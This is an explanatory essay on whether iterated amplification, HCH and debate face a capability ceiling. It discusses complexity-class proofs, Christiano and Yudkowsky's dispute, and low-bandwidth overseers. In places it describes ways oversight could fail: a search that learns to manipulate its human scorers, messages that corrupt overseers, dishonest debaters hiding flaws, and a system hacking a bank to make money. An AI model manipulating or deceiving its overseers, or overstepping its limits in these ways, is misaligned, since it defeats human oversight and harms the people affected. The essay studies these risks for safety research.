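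This reply considerably weakens the third premise, because an obstacle that consists of information about the world lasts only until the system can get that information another way. But the reply does not remove the problem, because relearning takes time and data, and the tree would need to be good at learning. Some of what people know about learning may itself be a skill of this kind.

### Never, too expensive, or not understood

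People who argue for a ceiling may mean that amplification never produces some ability, that it does so only with an impractical amount of resources, or that it does so only through procedures that none of the people involved understands. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to another, and may even count against it.

Unlimited HCH can probably produce any ability that depends only on computation. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, compares training schemes by the hardest class of problems that a perfectly trained model would always solve correctly. He assumes that the human can solve every problem in P but nothing harder. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. A model that only imitates this human is also limited to P.

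With HCH, the human can go further by simulating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The human carries out one step and asks a copy what happens from there. That copy carries out the next step and asks another copy, and so on until the machine halts and the answer is passed back along the chain to the human.

If people send each other only ordinary text (weak HCH), a Turing machine's tape soon becomes too long to read or copy. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) avoids this by never sending the whole tape. To find the machine's state at step *i*, the human asks for its state and the nearby symbols at step *i* − 1. The messages stay short even when the machine runs for a very long time, because even step one trillion takes only 13 digits to write. This method solves every problem in EXP, the class of problems that take at most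 exponentially many steps. If messages can also contain pointers to text that nobody has to read in full (strong HCH), the tree of people can solve every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in finite time.

These results are about perfect models, and we can conclude little from them about practical ones. A commenter on Hubinger's earlier post argued that we presumably can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P, so no trained model will be the perfect one in the proofs. Another objected that complexity classes describe people badly, since a person can solve small examples of a very hard kind of problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. In practice, someone also has to know which Turing machine to run. Still, the proofs make it hard to maintain that HCH could *never* match a program found by end-to-end training, since the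 people could in principle run that program by hand. Information that nobody can compute or look up, like *f*, remains permanently out of reach.

Doing this by hand would take an impractical amount of work, and so would a much more sensible tree. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels of people could do if each person worked for one day and asked ten questions. He guessed that they could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could use pointers. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and would take about three million person-years of work. The commenter was not persuaded, because a day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

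But nobody would run the whole tree. At any moment, developers need only one person and a few assistants, because distillation has already trained the model to do the work of the lower levels. When a commenter on Yudkowsky's critique complained that some of Christiano's suggestions were too slow to be competitive, Christiano answered that the amplification process was never meant to be competitive. A wasteful decomposition means more rounds of amplification, but he expected progress to be limited mainly by how fast the model learns. A convincing argument about cost therefore has to show that training would be expensive, and the size of the imaginary tree does not show that.

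Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) proposes a standard for overseers that takes their computing power into account. Christiano asks whether large teams of people can carry out reasoning of any complexity, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. Roughly, a family of overseers is *universal* if, for any computation C, it includes an overseer better informed than C about everything C could reasonably be said to believe. He is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than C, and compares this with a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown.

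*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* tests this idea on Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for sudden and seemingly inexplicable insights. If an AI theorem-prover reasoned as Ramanujan did, people reasoning in explicit verbal steps could check its results, but it is less clear that they could find them. One commenter thought that HCH would have to work out how and why the prover succeeds and then reproduce its reasoning. That might be possible, but the computation required could grow faster than any polynomial in the computation the prover uses.

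Another commenter thought the Ramanujan legend was exaggerated. He is said to have noticed on the spot that 1729, the number of a taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written this down years before. Berndt believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step. If so, he is a poor example of reasoning that cannot be broken down. The worry about overhead remains, because it applies to any effective system whose workings are opaque, such as a large neural network.

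Such a system could also hit a ceiling if its developers forbid procedures that nobody understands. In the Turing-machine proofs, the tree gains abilities because people copy symbols without knowing what the program is for, so their good intentions have no effect on how it behaves. Yudkowsky emphasizes this point, and Christiano agrees that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful computation this way. He says that amplification works only if it can increase capability without carrying out harmful computations. If developers forbid these procedures for safety, any ability that depends on them becomes unavailable in practice, even though HCH could have supplied it.

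### What the restriction costs

The effect of a restriction also depends on whether it applies to the training target or to the reasoning of the finished model. The 2018 scheme of Christiano and colleagues restricts only the target, since the finished model doesn't have to break questions into pieces as its teachers did. The model may therefore learn to answer quickly a question that HCH can answer only slowly, but it never learns to answer one that HCH can't answer at all.

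A system that must use human-readable steps whenever it runs faces a stricter limit than a distilled system. It must repeat inefficient steps every time it answers a question. It also cannot use any method that works only when the problem is taken as a whole, even if a tree of people could have taught it the right answers. Evidence that readable reasoning is slow or weak therefore counts heavily against such systems and much less against distilled ones.

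The fourth premise, that end-to-end training has no comparable limit, is true in one respect, since such training can adopt any method that gets good results, whether or not anyone can explain it. Christiano gives the example of a program that searches for simple rules that correctly label a set of images, then applies the best one to new images. We would trust the rule because of its record. He thinks an amplified overseer could sometimes trust a rule for the same reason. Given the rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, the overseer can check it against past cases, see that it predicts them well, and work out what follows from it. This is much harder when the successful rule is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room, from which the overseer has to extract facts about the people inside.

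In another respect the premise is too generous to end-to-end training, which needs a result to optimise. Where the only measurable result is a proxy, the quality of the proxy limits the system. The premise is therefore strongest in areas such as games and formal mathematics, where developers have little need for amplification. The comparison matters most for work like running a company or directing research, where some results are measurable and others aren't.

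Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much of a slowdown would be acceptable. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version of the plan to involve training a million predictors and checking them against one another, which would have taken a million times as much computation. He did not believe that any project could have a millionfold advantage over its rivals, but he would consider a slowdown closer to 20 to 1. Christiano, who had by then moved to other techniques, thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed".

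The twofold slowdown in the 2018 experiments would be acceptable to both, although those tasks were very simple. Both figures concern slowdown, which a developer can partly offset with more computers, but more computers would not help with an obstruction like *f*. A developer who spent ten times as much on extra copies of the person would still not learn the value of *f* for even one string of N + 1 bits.

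## Can a group solve a problem that none of its members understands?

Christiano's random function is an artificial example of something that only a long, uninterrupted session can reveal. Difficult ideas may be a realistic example. If a theory takes years to learn and everyone in the tree works for a single day, nobody in the tree learns it, however large the tree is. The tree can then use the theory only if a group can work with an idea that none of its members understands.

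### Two hard cases

Christiano raised this difficulty against his own proposal in 2016. He imagined a group that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, although none of its members has ever encountered calculus and each works for one day. The natural plan requires at least one member to understand the theory, but perhaps nobody could be taught enough in a day. Many people would then each have to understand a little of it, and together they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

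The members can leave notes for one another, which helps up to a point. Suppose a student ordinarily needs 1,000 hours to learn general relativity, and the group's notes eventually make studying ten times as fast. A newcomer still needs 100 hours and has at most 24. Some tasks don't require knowing the whole theory. For example, a person who knows only arithmetic can check the numbers in a worked example. But noticing that an appealing analogy will mislead readers two chapters later seems to require someone who knows how the parts of the theory fit together.

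In Yudkowsky's version, from his 2018 critique, the group has to invent Hessian-free optimisation. This is a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that records those changes. The group's members are clever, but they start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their one day. Yudkowsky admitted that the method had already gone out of use. He picked it because it has no obvious everyday analogy. People can partly understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no analogy for Hessian-free optimisation that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. Even if there were one, he doubted that people without calculus would think of it.

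From the start, Yudkowsky ruled out having the group operate a Turing machine that runs a generally intelligent program. A group can get right answers from a procedure its members don't understand. People who know only their times tables and how to carry can multiply two fifty-digit numbers by following written instructions, with no idea why the instructions work. But somebody who understood multiplication wrote those instructions, and Yudkowsky's group has nobody who understands its problem to write instructions for it.

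This produces a dilemma. Either some member understands the idea, which takes more than a day, or the members carry out a program they don't understand, and their good intentions no longer determine what it does. Yudkowsky could see no other way for many people of modest ability to produce a powerful understanding, but Christiano's scheme needs one. Each member has to understand a small question and why its answer helps with the question above it, and the answers have to combine into knowledge that no member holds. Distillation doesn't remove the dilemma, because training doesn't push the model to write a better textbook than the group it learns from would.

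### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

When Yudkowsky asked what the tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a day and pass around the phone numbers of other people, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who reads only English answers letters in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle used it to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole arrangement might understand Chinese, but points out that the person following the rulebook still couldn't use it to order the dinner they wanted.

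Someone who copies symbols for a program that designs neural networks can't tell whether the networks will help run a hospital or commit fraud. Letting the copyists write a different symbol when they think they should changes little, because they don't know what the symbols mean. A tree of kind and honest people could therefore do something cruel without any of them noticing.

Christiano replied that his argument "isn't that 'a system made of aligned neurons is aligned,'" where an aligned system is one that tries to do what its users want. He thinks systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, meaning that something inside them searches for whatever scores well by some measure. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such a search, and repeat. By this standard the multiplication team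 is safe, although nobody in it understands multiplication, because its procedure involves no search.

He also conceded that trustworthy people can set off a harmful search by working together in the wrong way. Yudkowsky imagined a tree so large that it amounts to a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many variations, keeps the ones that score best and varies those again. Here the members' approval determines the scores. If the search is much smarter than the people doing the scoring, he expects it to find proposals that manipulate them. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human approval has the same problem, which amplification was supposed to avoid.

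So somebody has to be able to recognise a harmful search, possibly inside a program that no member can read. Testing the program's output is not enough. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and see that it solves cubes, but it is much harder to establish that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits a mobile-phone signal. Christiano planned to have a smarter overseer examine the weaker agent's workings, and to look for situations in which the agent would misbehave or for a proof that it wouldn't. He thought both were hard, and said that if someone persuaded him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The smarter overseer is itself an amplified person, so the plan works only as far as such a group can understand what it is inspecting, and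 Yudkowsky doubts that it can.

Christiano traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the question of how far people can decompose thinking, and hoped experiments would settle it. He didn't plan to test the Hessian-free case itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning's abilities in 2018. But he thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him, and wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky expected it to fail. Researchers later tried splitting problems among real people and models. The theoretical results are more precise, but they concern idealised people.

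### What an idealised group can compute

Hubinger's comparison of training schemes by complexity class built on an earlier analysis of debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, considered two perfect AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and replaced the human judge with a program, H, that always finishes in polynomial time. If H answers a question *q* alone, it can solve only problems in P. If Alice may offer a piece of evidence *x* for H to check, the scheme can solve any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. In symbols, the answer is yes when

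∃x. H(q, x)

which means that some *x* exists that makes H accept. If Bob may respond with *y*, Alice needs an *x* that survives every possible response:

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

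Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question about a huge number of cases. There are 11 primes from 0 to 31. Suppose Alice claims there are 12. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says there are 6 below 16, which is correct, and 6 from 16 upwards, where there are actually 5. Bob picks the upper half. Alice has to split that in turn, and Bob again picks a half in which her count is wrong. After five splits a single number is left, say 30, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks it and Alice loses. The judge only had to add pairs of counts and test one number. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the range has more than 10³⁰ members, but the same method needs only 100 splits.

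Amplification can solve this problem with a tree. A person asks one copy how many primes there are in the lower half of the range, asks another about the upper half, and adds the two answers. Irving and colleagues note that recursion to a polynomial depth is another way of defining PSPACE, so they expected the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory. The tree also avoids the dilemma, because everyone in it understands their own question and why the person above wants the answer, even though the full count is far beyond any of them. But counting splits into smaller cases of the same task, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a textbook.

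The proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the members work through a Turing machine's run step by step, a method he excluded. One reader of Hubinger's proofs found them less convincing than the debate result for a related reason. Nobody expects the real schemes to work by simulating Turing machines, whereas debate is supposed to work in practice by narrowing a disagreement down to one small point.

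These classes are also lower bounds, which depend on the proofs that people have found so far. Hubinger first showed only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, then raised the bound to EXP by breaking the problem into smaller questions, without assuming that the people in the tree were more capable. This is some reason to be cautious about declaring that a problem can't be split, since the right subquestions may not have occurred to anyone yet.

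A judge may need to look at remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge has to read. In their main protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. Bob can point to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob has given, the value Alice claims for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge needs to read no more than

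log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, and the protocol will usually need more, depending on the size of the circuit.

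After reading those 43 bits, the judge knows whether one gate is correct but has learned nothing about what the circuit does. The judge relies on Bob to point to an error if there is one. So the result supports the idea that a person can supervise reasoning they don't understand, as long as its steps have exact rules and a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

### Checking a step without the concept

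Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". One reason is that their theorem shows only that each problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters would solve it, and this judge can differ from problem to problem. In the prime-counting debate, it is obvious what the judge should do at the end. For the textbook, someone would first have to turn "explains general relativity well" into a test that a simple program could apply to one small claim, and nobody knows how to do that.

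A method's complexity class is also a poor guide to how easy it is to follow. Debate can reach PSPACE, but so can a method in which a single all-powerful prover convinces a polynomial-time checker that an answer is correct. In the known protocol for this, the checker tests polynomials over finite fields at random points. A person who could easily judge the prime-counting debate might not understand these tests at all.

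In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice and Bob debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They keep arguing until their disagreement narrows to a single inference. Both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong.

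Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and did not claim to know whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. Long debates are another difficulty. A judge who can keep only three statements in mind at a time could in theory decide a debate of a hundred statements, but real people working this way may make more mistakes. The amount an overseer can take in at once also matters for amplification.

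The functor example works because mathematicians have given the words exact rules of use. Much other reasoning depends on concepts that nobody has formalised. If an engineer calls a design brittle, someone who lacks that concept can't check the judgement by its logical form. Unfamiliar methods of reasoning cause the same problem. A judge who has never learned how to combine probabilities can't tell whether a debater has weighed the evidence correctly. The debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues say "might prove to be impossible". The one-day workers in Yudkowsky's example would have the same difficulty with most of calculus.

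Later theory has removed some of the other idealisations. The halving method can check a long simulation, just as it can check a count of primes, but only if the simulation contains no chance events. Otherwise, a dishonest debater can choose the "random" outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. The original framework also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that can handle chance events and that require only a polynomial number of steps from the honest debater, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. These protocols greatly reduce the computation that honest debate requires of the AI systems, but they do less to help the human judge understand unfamiliar concepts.

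Theorists may also eventually be able to say more about limits. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the open question of when it is provably impossible for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. An impossibility result for a realistic kind of overseer would bear on the capability ceiling much more directly than the existing theorems, which mostly show what perfect systems could do.

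### Lessons from human organisations

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks everyday experience has largely answered the question. Companies and government offices have long divided up intellectual work and have strong reasons to do it well. In a 2022 post, which he presented as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, he called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expected it to fail in the ways bureaucracies fail. He accepts that some work divides well, such as production on an assembly line. But a general method has to divide every subproblem it meets, and a single one that doesn't divide may ruin the result.

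Wentworth gives the example of a contract written by a business owner, who knows what it should achieve, and a lawyer, who knows the law. He expects it to be worse than one written by a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. An engineer commenting on the post had noticed something similar in design teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to explain things to one another constantly, until their knowledge of the whole task overlaps heavily. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see this. The engineer was sure the project would fail if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

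Another commenter objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly all start-ups sold for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that the question is whether groups could do this without anyone taking on a very large part of the work. This seems right, because employees can spend years learning their jobs. A successful company is good evidence that labour can be divided among people who understand a great deal, but only weak evidence about what a group could do if each member had just a day.

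Wentworth thinks a major limit on organisations is credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad. If the answer at the top of a large tree is wrong, any of thousands of subanswers could have caused the error, and the person at the top has read only a few of them.

He also expects persuasive but wrong messages to spread, even if nobody means any harm. Someone far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, each person passes it on, whether or not it is true. If one in a million of the 1.1 billion people in Christiano's ten-level tree sent such a message, about 1,100 messages would be on their way up, and the most persuasive would tend to reach the top. Wentworth said he would be a lot more hopeful about a group that could run experiments, which would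 give it some check on ideas that only sound convincing.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, nevertheless doubted that the failures of human organisations carry over to it. People in a firm have different interests, while the members of the tree are copies of one person and want the same things. Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of why markets and firms are inefficient all depend on conflicting interests. Without them, most of the inefficiencies in their models would vanish, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Organisations also have to limit how many people they use because labour is expensive, whereas a tree with unlimited free labour could assign as many members as it liked to coordinating the others.

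Wentworth drew a different conclusion from the same economic literature. He thinks credit assignment is difficult mainly because the information is hard to get, so shared goals would not remove the difficulty. He worked at start-ups of around 20 people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Although the residents trusted one another to report their risks honestly, the charge still saved them a great deal of argument because it gave each of them a simple measure of the risk an outing posed to the others.

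Dai accepted the point about information, but replied that conflicting interests make the problem worse, since people then have a reason to misstate their costs. Detailed and laborious work is also much less of a problem when labour is free. He did not think Wentworth had explained why shared aims and unlimited labour together would still not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations. His reply is strongest on credit assignment, where extra members could trace an error back through the tree, and weaker on persuasive messages, which can spread without any conflict of interest. Copies of one person also share that person's blind spots, so an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the next one up the tree, and adding more copies as checkers may not help much.

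Rohin Shah added two differences. First, after 100 rounds in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. This didn't persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Second, one model fills every position in the tree, so developers can prepare an elaborate system for cooperating once and every copy will know it, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if the hopes for HCH rest on it, the proposals should make it much more central, and testing such systems on people should be a high priority.

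## How much must the overseer see at once?

A persuasive but wrong message can move up a tree of human overseers only if the overseers along the way read it. Christiano proposed to prevent this by showing each overseer too little at a time to contain a dangerous message. But people need to see a whole sentence or picture to use many of their skills, and a tree of overseers restricted in this way would lose those skills.

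### Wide and narrow views

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that discussions of the method had mixed up two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question and can read as much of it as time allows, as well as the assistants' answers. The people in the solubility and transit examples work this way. A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only questions and assistants' answers that belong to a fixed, finite set of inputs. The overseer uses pointers, like those in strong HCH, to pass on anything larger without reading it. For instance, an overseer asked to translate document 1 might, without opening it, tell one assistant to divide it into sentences and others to translate each sentence.

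The narrow version exists for security reasons. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project, or blackmail. Extra copies of the person don't protect against attacks because they share the same weaknesses, and adding copies makes it more likely that one will come across an attack and pass it on.

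Christiano's remedy depends on a measure of how complex a question is. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k₀ the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If k₀ is less than kₐ, a group can break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, which makes the group harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano would build groups out of groups in the same way until no feasible attack remained.

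To define complexity, he imagines a person choosing questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods. If μ(Q) is the chance that this person chooses Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so the less likely a question is to come up, the more complex it is. Subquestions tend to be simpler because many different questions lead to the same one. "When did it happen?" helps to settle whether an event was a cause of the Great Depression, and equally whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

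### What a hundred million inputs can hold

Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but did not know where in between the attacks would start. Saunders treats the two figures as sizes for the set of inputs an overseer may see. This is nearly the same thing because probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a chance of 1 in 10⁸ or more of being drawn.

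The number of bits needed to pick out one member of a set is the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. That gives about 27 bits for 10⁸ inputs and about 100 bits for 10³⁰. A pixel with sixteen possible shades of grey takes 4 bits, and a word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13. Saunders gives these equivalents:

| What fits in one input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
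| Pixels in sixteen shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |

At the lower limit, an overseer could read "sugar solubility" but not the question of whether sugar is more soluble than salt.

People could check a set of 10⁸ inputs for attacks. By Christiano's estimate, a person who handles one question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a year of full-time work, so a team of ten would need 50 years. He suspected that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the time to between three weeks and five years. No such search could cover 10³⁰ inputs. A machine that tested a billion every second would take about 30 trillion years. Christiano offered no data on how often short messages corrupt careful people, so both limits are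 guesses.

Even with safe inputs, trustworthy people could also set off a harmful search together. In Christiano's example, one overseer asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but together they produce hard optimisation of an imperfect description. Saunders also raised the concern that if each person sees very little, a malicious input may be harder for the system as a whole to detect.

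### Replacing the person with a table

If the set of inputs is finite, developers could record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a look-up table. At Christiano's rate of work, 500 people could fill in a table with 10⁸ entries in one year. The whole tree would then consist of look-ups. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that copies of such a table could perform some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could, with any amount of amplification.

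This doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, even though it makes the low-bandwidth overseer sound hopeless. An ordinary logic gate is a table with four rows, and engineers build computers out of such gates. But somebody has to know how to arrange them. In the low-bandwidth scheme, the table's entries must also supply the arrangement, since they determine which subquestions appear in the tree.

Christiano calls a table that could do this a "core" for reasoning. He argues that if people can reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, some core must exist, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a *small* core would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, he thought it equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from people.

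The table does have one advantage over a person answering on the spot, because its makers can spend as long as they like on each entry. In a later discussion, Saunders suggested training the overseers in AI safety, writing them a manual and having colleagues try to trick them before using any of their answers. But the makers must also do much of the hard thinking in advance. A high-bandwidth overseer faced with a difficult philosophical question can read a summary of the considerations and use judgement. The makers of the table would have to work out how a tree of two-word exchanges should deal with such a question, or at least how it should learn to.

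### Skills that need the whole

Translation is Wei Dai's example of a skill that people can use only on the kind of input they practised with. The French word *avocat* means either "lawyer" or "avocado". An overseer who sees only that word and the one after it can list both meanings but may be unable to choose between them. A translator who sees the whole sentence chooses at once, often without being able to explain how. Christiano expects translation to get worse as amplification proceeds, until the system may know no French and can only recommend consulting a dictionary. Here too, he proposes that the system relearn the skill from outside sources, such as human translators.

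Christiano was more optimistic about recognising pictures because of a game he had played. In his description, which Saunders quotes, two debaters argue in front of a judge about what an image shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify the image by following the same claims in reverse, from pixels to edges to ears to cat.

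Irving and colleagues had people debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie. If Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob might claim that the green is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. These games were informal, but the researchers also measured results in a simpler game, judged by a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, the network was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

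So a judge can do a lot with very little of a picture if somebody chooses the pieces well. But even this judge received more information than Christiano's lower limit allows, because its input also included the pixels' positions, and six positions in a 28-by-28 grid take about 48 bits.

A more careful version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, suggests that the choice of pieces matters more than the argument. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four. On handwritten digits, the judge was about 61% accurate with random squares. Its accuracy reached about 94% when an agent that could see the whole image chose the squares, and the judge had trained on such squares and could see the agent's proposed answer. Adding an opponent who chose half of the squares made almost no difference. Small colour photographs were much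 harder. In one run, the agent's answers were right 46% of the time with an opponent and 45% without, while a classifier that saw the whole photograph scored 71%.

In all these games, the players who choose what to reveal have seen the whole picture. Low-bandwidth amplification has no such player, so its overseers would have to start from the pixels and work out which edges might matter before anyone had reason to suspect a cat. The games therefore support the claim that a narrow overseer can check an answer, which matters for debate, but they are much weaker evidence that a tree of narrow overseers can find one.

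Using a cat also makes the game easier, because people can say what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A commenter proposed using photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can reliably tell them apart without being able to describe the difference, so an honest debater might have no simpler claim to make.

### Problems whose parts interact

A problem can also be hard to split because its factors matter only in combination. Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many such factors people can consider together. Each participant had to complete a verbal description so that it matched a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, such as people's preferences among cakes. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students used to reading this kind of data.

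If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, there is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If that difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. The researchers designed the problems so that participants would have to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford said in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information* (2005) that people working on four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

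The study is good evidence that one person can grasp only a few interacting variables at once, but weaker evidence that a group could not handle more. With two options for each variable, a five-way interaction involves 32 bars. A group could calculate its size with 31 subtractions, by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting the results in pairs, and so on. Even a low-bandwidth overseer could do each subtraction, since there are 10⁸ ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. The group would get the right number, but if a decision required somebody to understand what that number meant for the cakes, subtraction would not be enough, and the high-bandwidth overseer would be stuck too.

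### Whether a narrow overseer could compete

Dai objected that a system with low-bandwidth overseers would not reason as a human does, because people have implicit knowledge that they cannot apply to fragments of a task. Saunders agreed, saying that people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn that method. This removes one of the main attractions of amplification, that a system trained on human reasoning should share people's common sense and find solutions they can understand.

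The loss could affect safety as well as ability. Dai argued that working out what a user means, and how to be helpful while leaving the user in control, also takes knowledge that people can't fully articulate. An overseer who sees two words at a time would take requests too literally. A system told to make money might hack into a bank without inferring that the user would think this wrong. Christiano regarded that as a failure of competence. He expected a capable system to avoid it and hoped that amplification would improve the system's model of its users. Dai saw a difficulty with learning such things from people outside the system, because showing them large pieces of a problem may corrupt them, while showing them only small pieces won't give the system the knowledge it needs.

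Dai also noticed that learning a task by breaking it into subquestions may be harder than learning the task directly. Christiano had sketched how a tree might interpret a sentence by dividing it in two, listing the plausible meanings of each part, and asking which combinations make sense. A model trained this way has to learn to answer all those subquestions, which amounts to learning linguistics. Ordinary translation systems learn directly from sentences paired with their translations. Similarly, a model might learn from examples to predict some property of a molecule long before it could learn to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics.

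Christiano accepted that this restricts amplification in general, since learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself. In the molecule example, he thought the system should use whatever structure let its unrestricted competitor make the prediction, even if nobody could explain why that structure worked. He thought developers would then need a separate argument that using it was safe. A model is likely to need more intermediate skills when tasks are split into smaller pieces, so the difficulty of learning the subtasks should be worst for low-bandwidth overseers.

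Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive, although he would have liked it to work. He preferred to protect the overseer from strange inputs by filtering them.

Researchers can still learn about low-bandwidth oversight by studying high-bandwidth overseers. As Saunders points out, if high-bandwidth overseers can't split a task successfully, low-bandwidth ones can't either. If the high-bandwidth overseers can, it might be possible to keep splitting their subtasks until the pieces are small enough for low-bandwidth overseers.

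## What happens to knowledge that no one can put into words?

Christiano responded to the loss of skills such as translation by suggesting that an AI system could relearn them from data. But the relearned skill may not be in a form that a person can use. A model that has learned French from millions of paired sentences stores that knowledge in its parameters, and it may be unable to explain why it translated *avocat* as "lawyer" rather than "avocado". In a 2020 essay, Christiano argued that AI systems will probably build up a lot of important knowledge of this kind, and that amplification will eventually fail to reproduce it.

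### What a trainer can check

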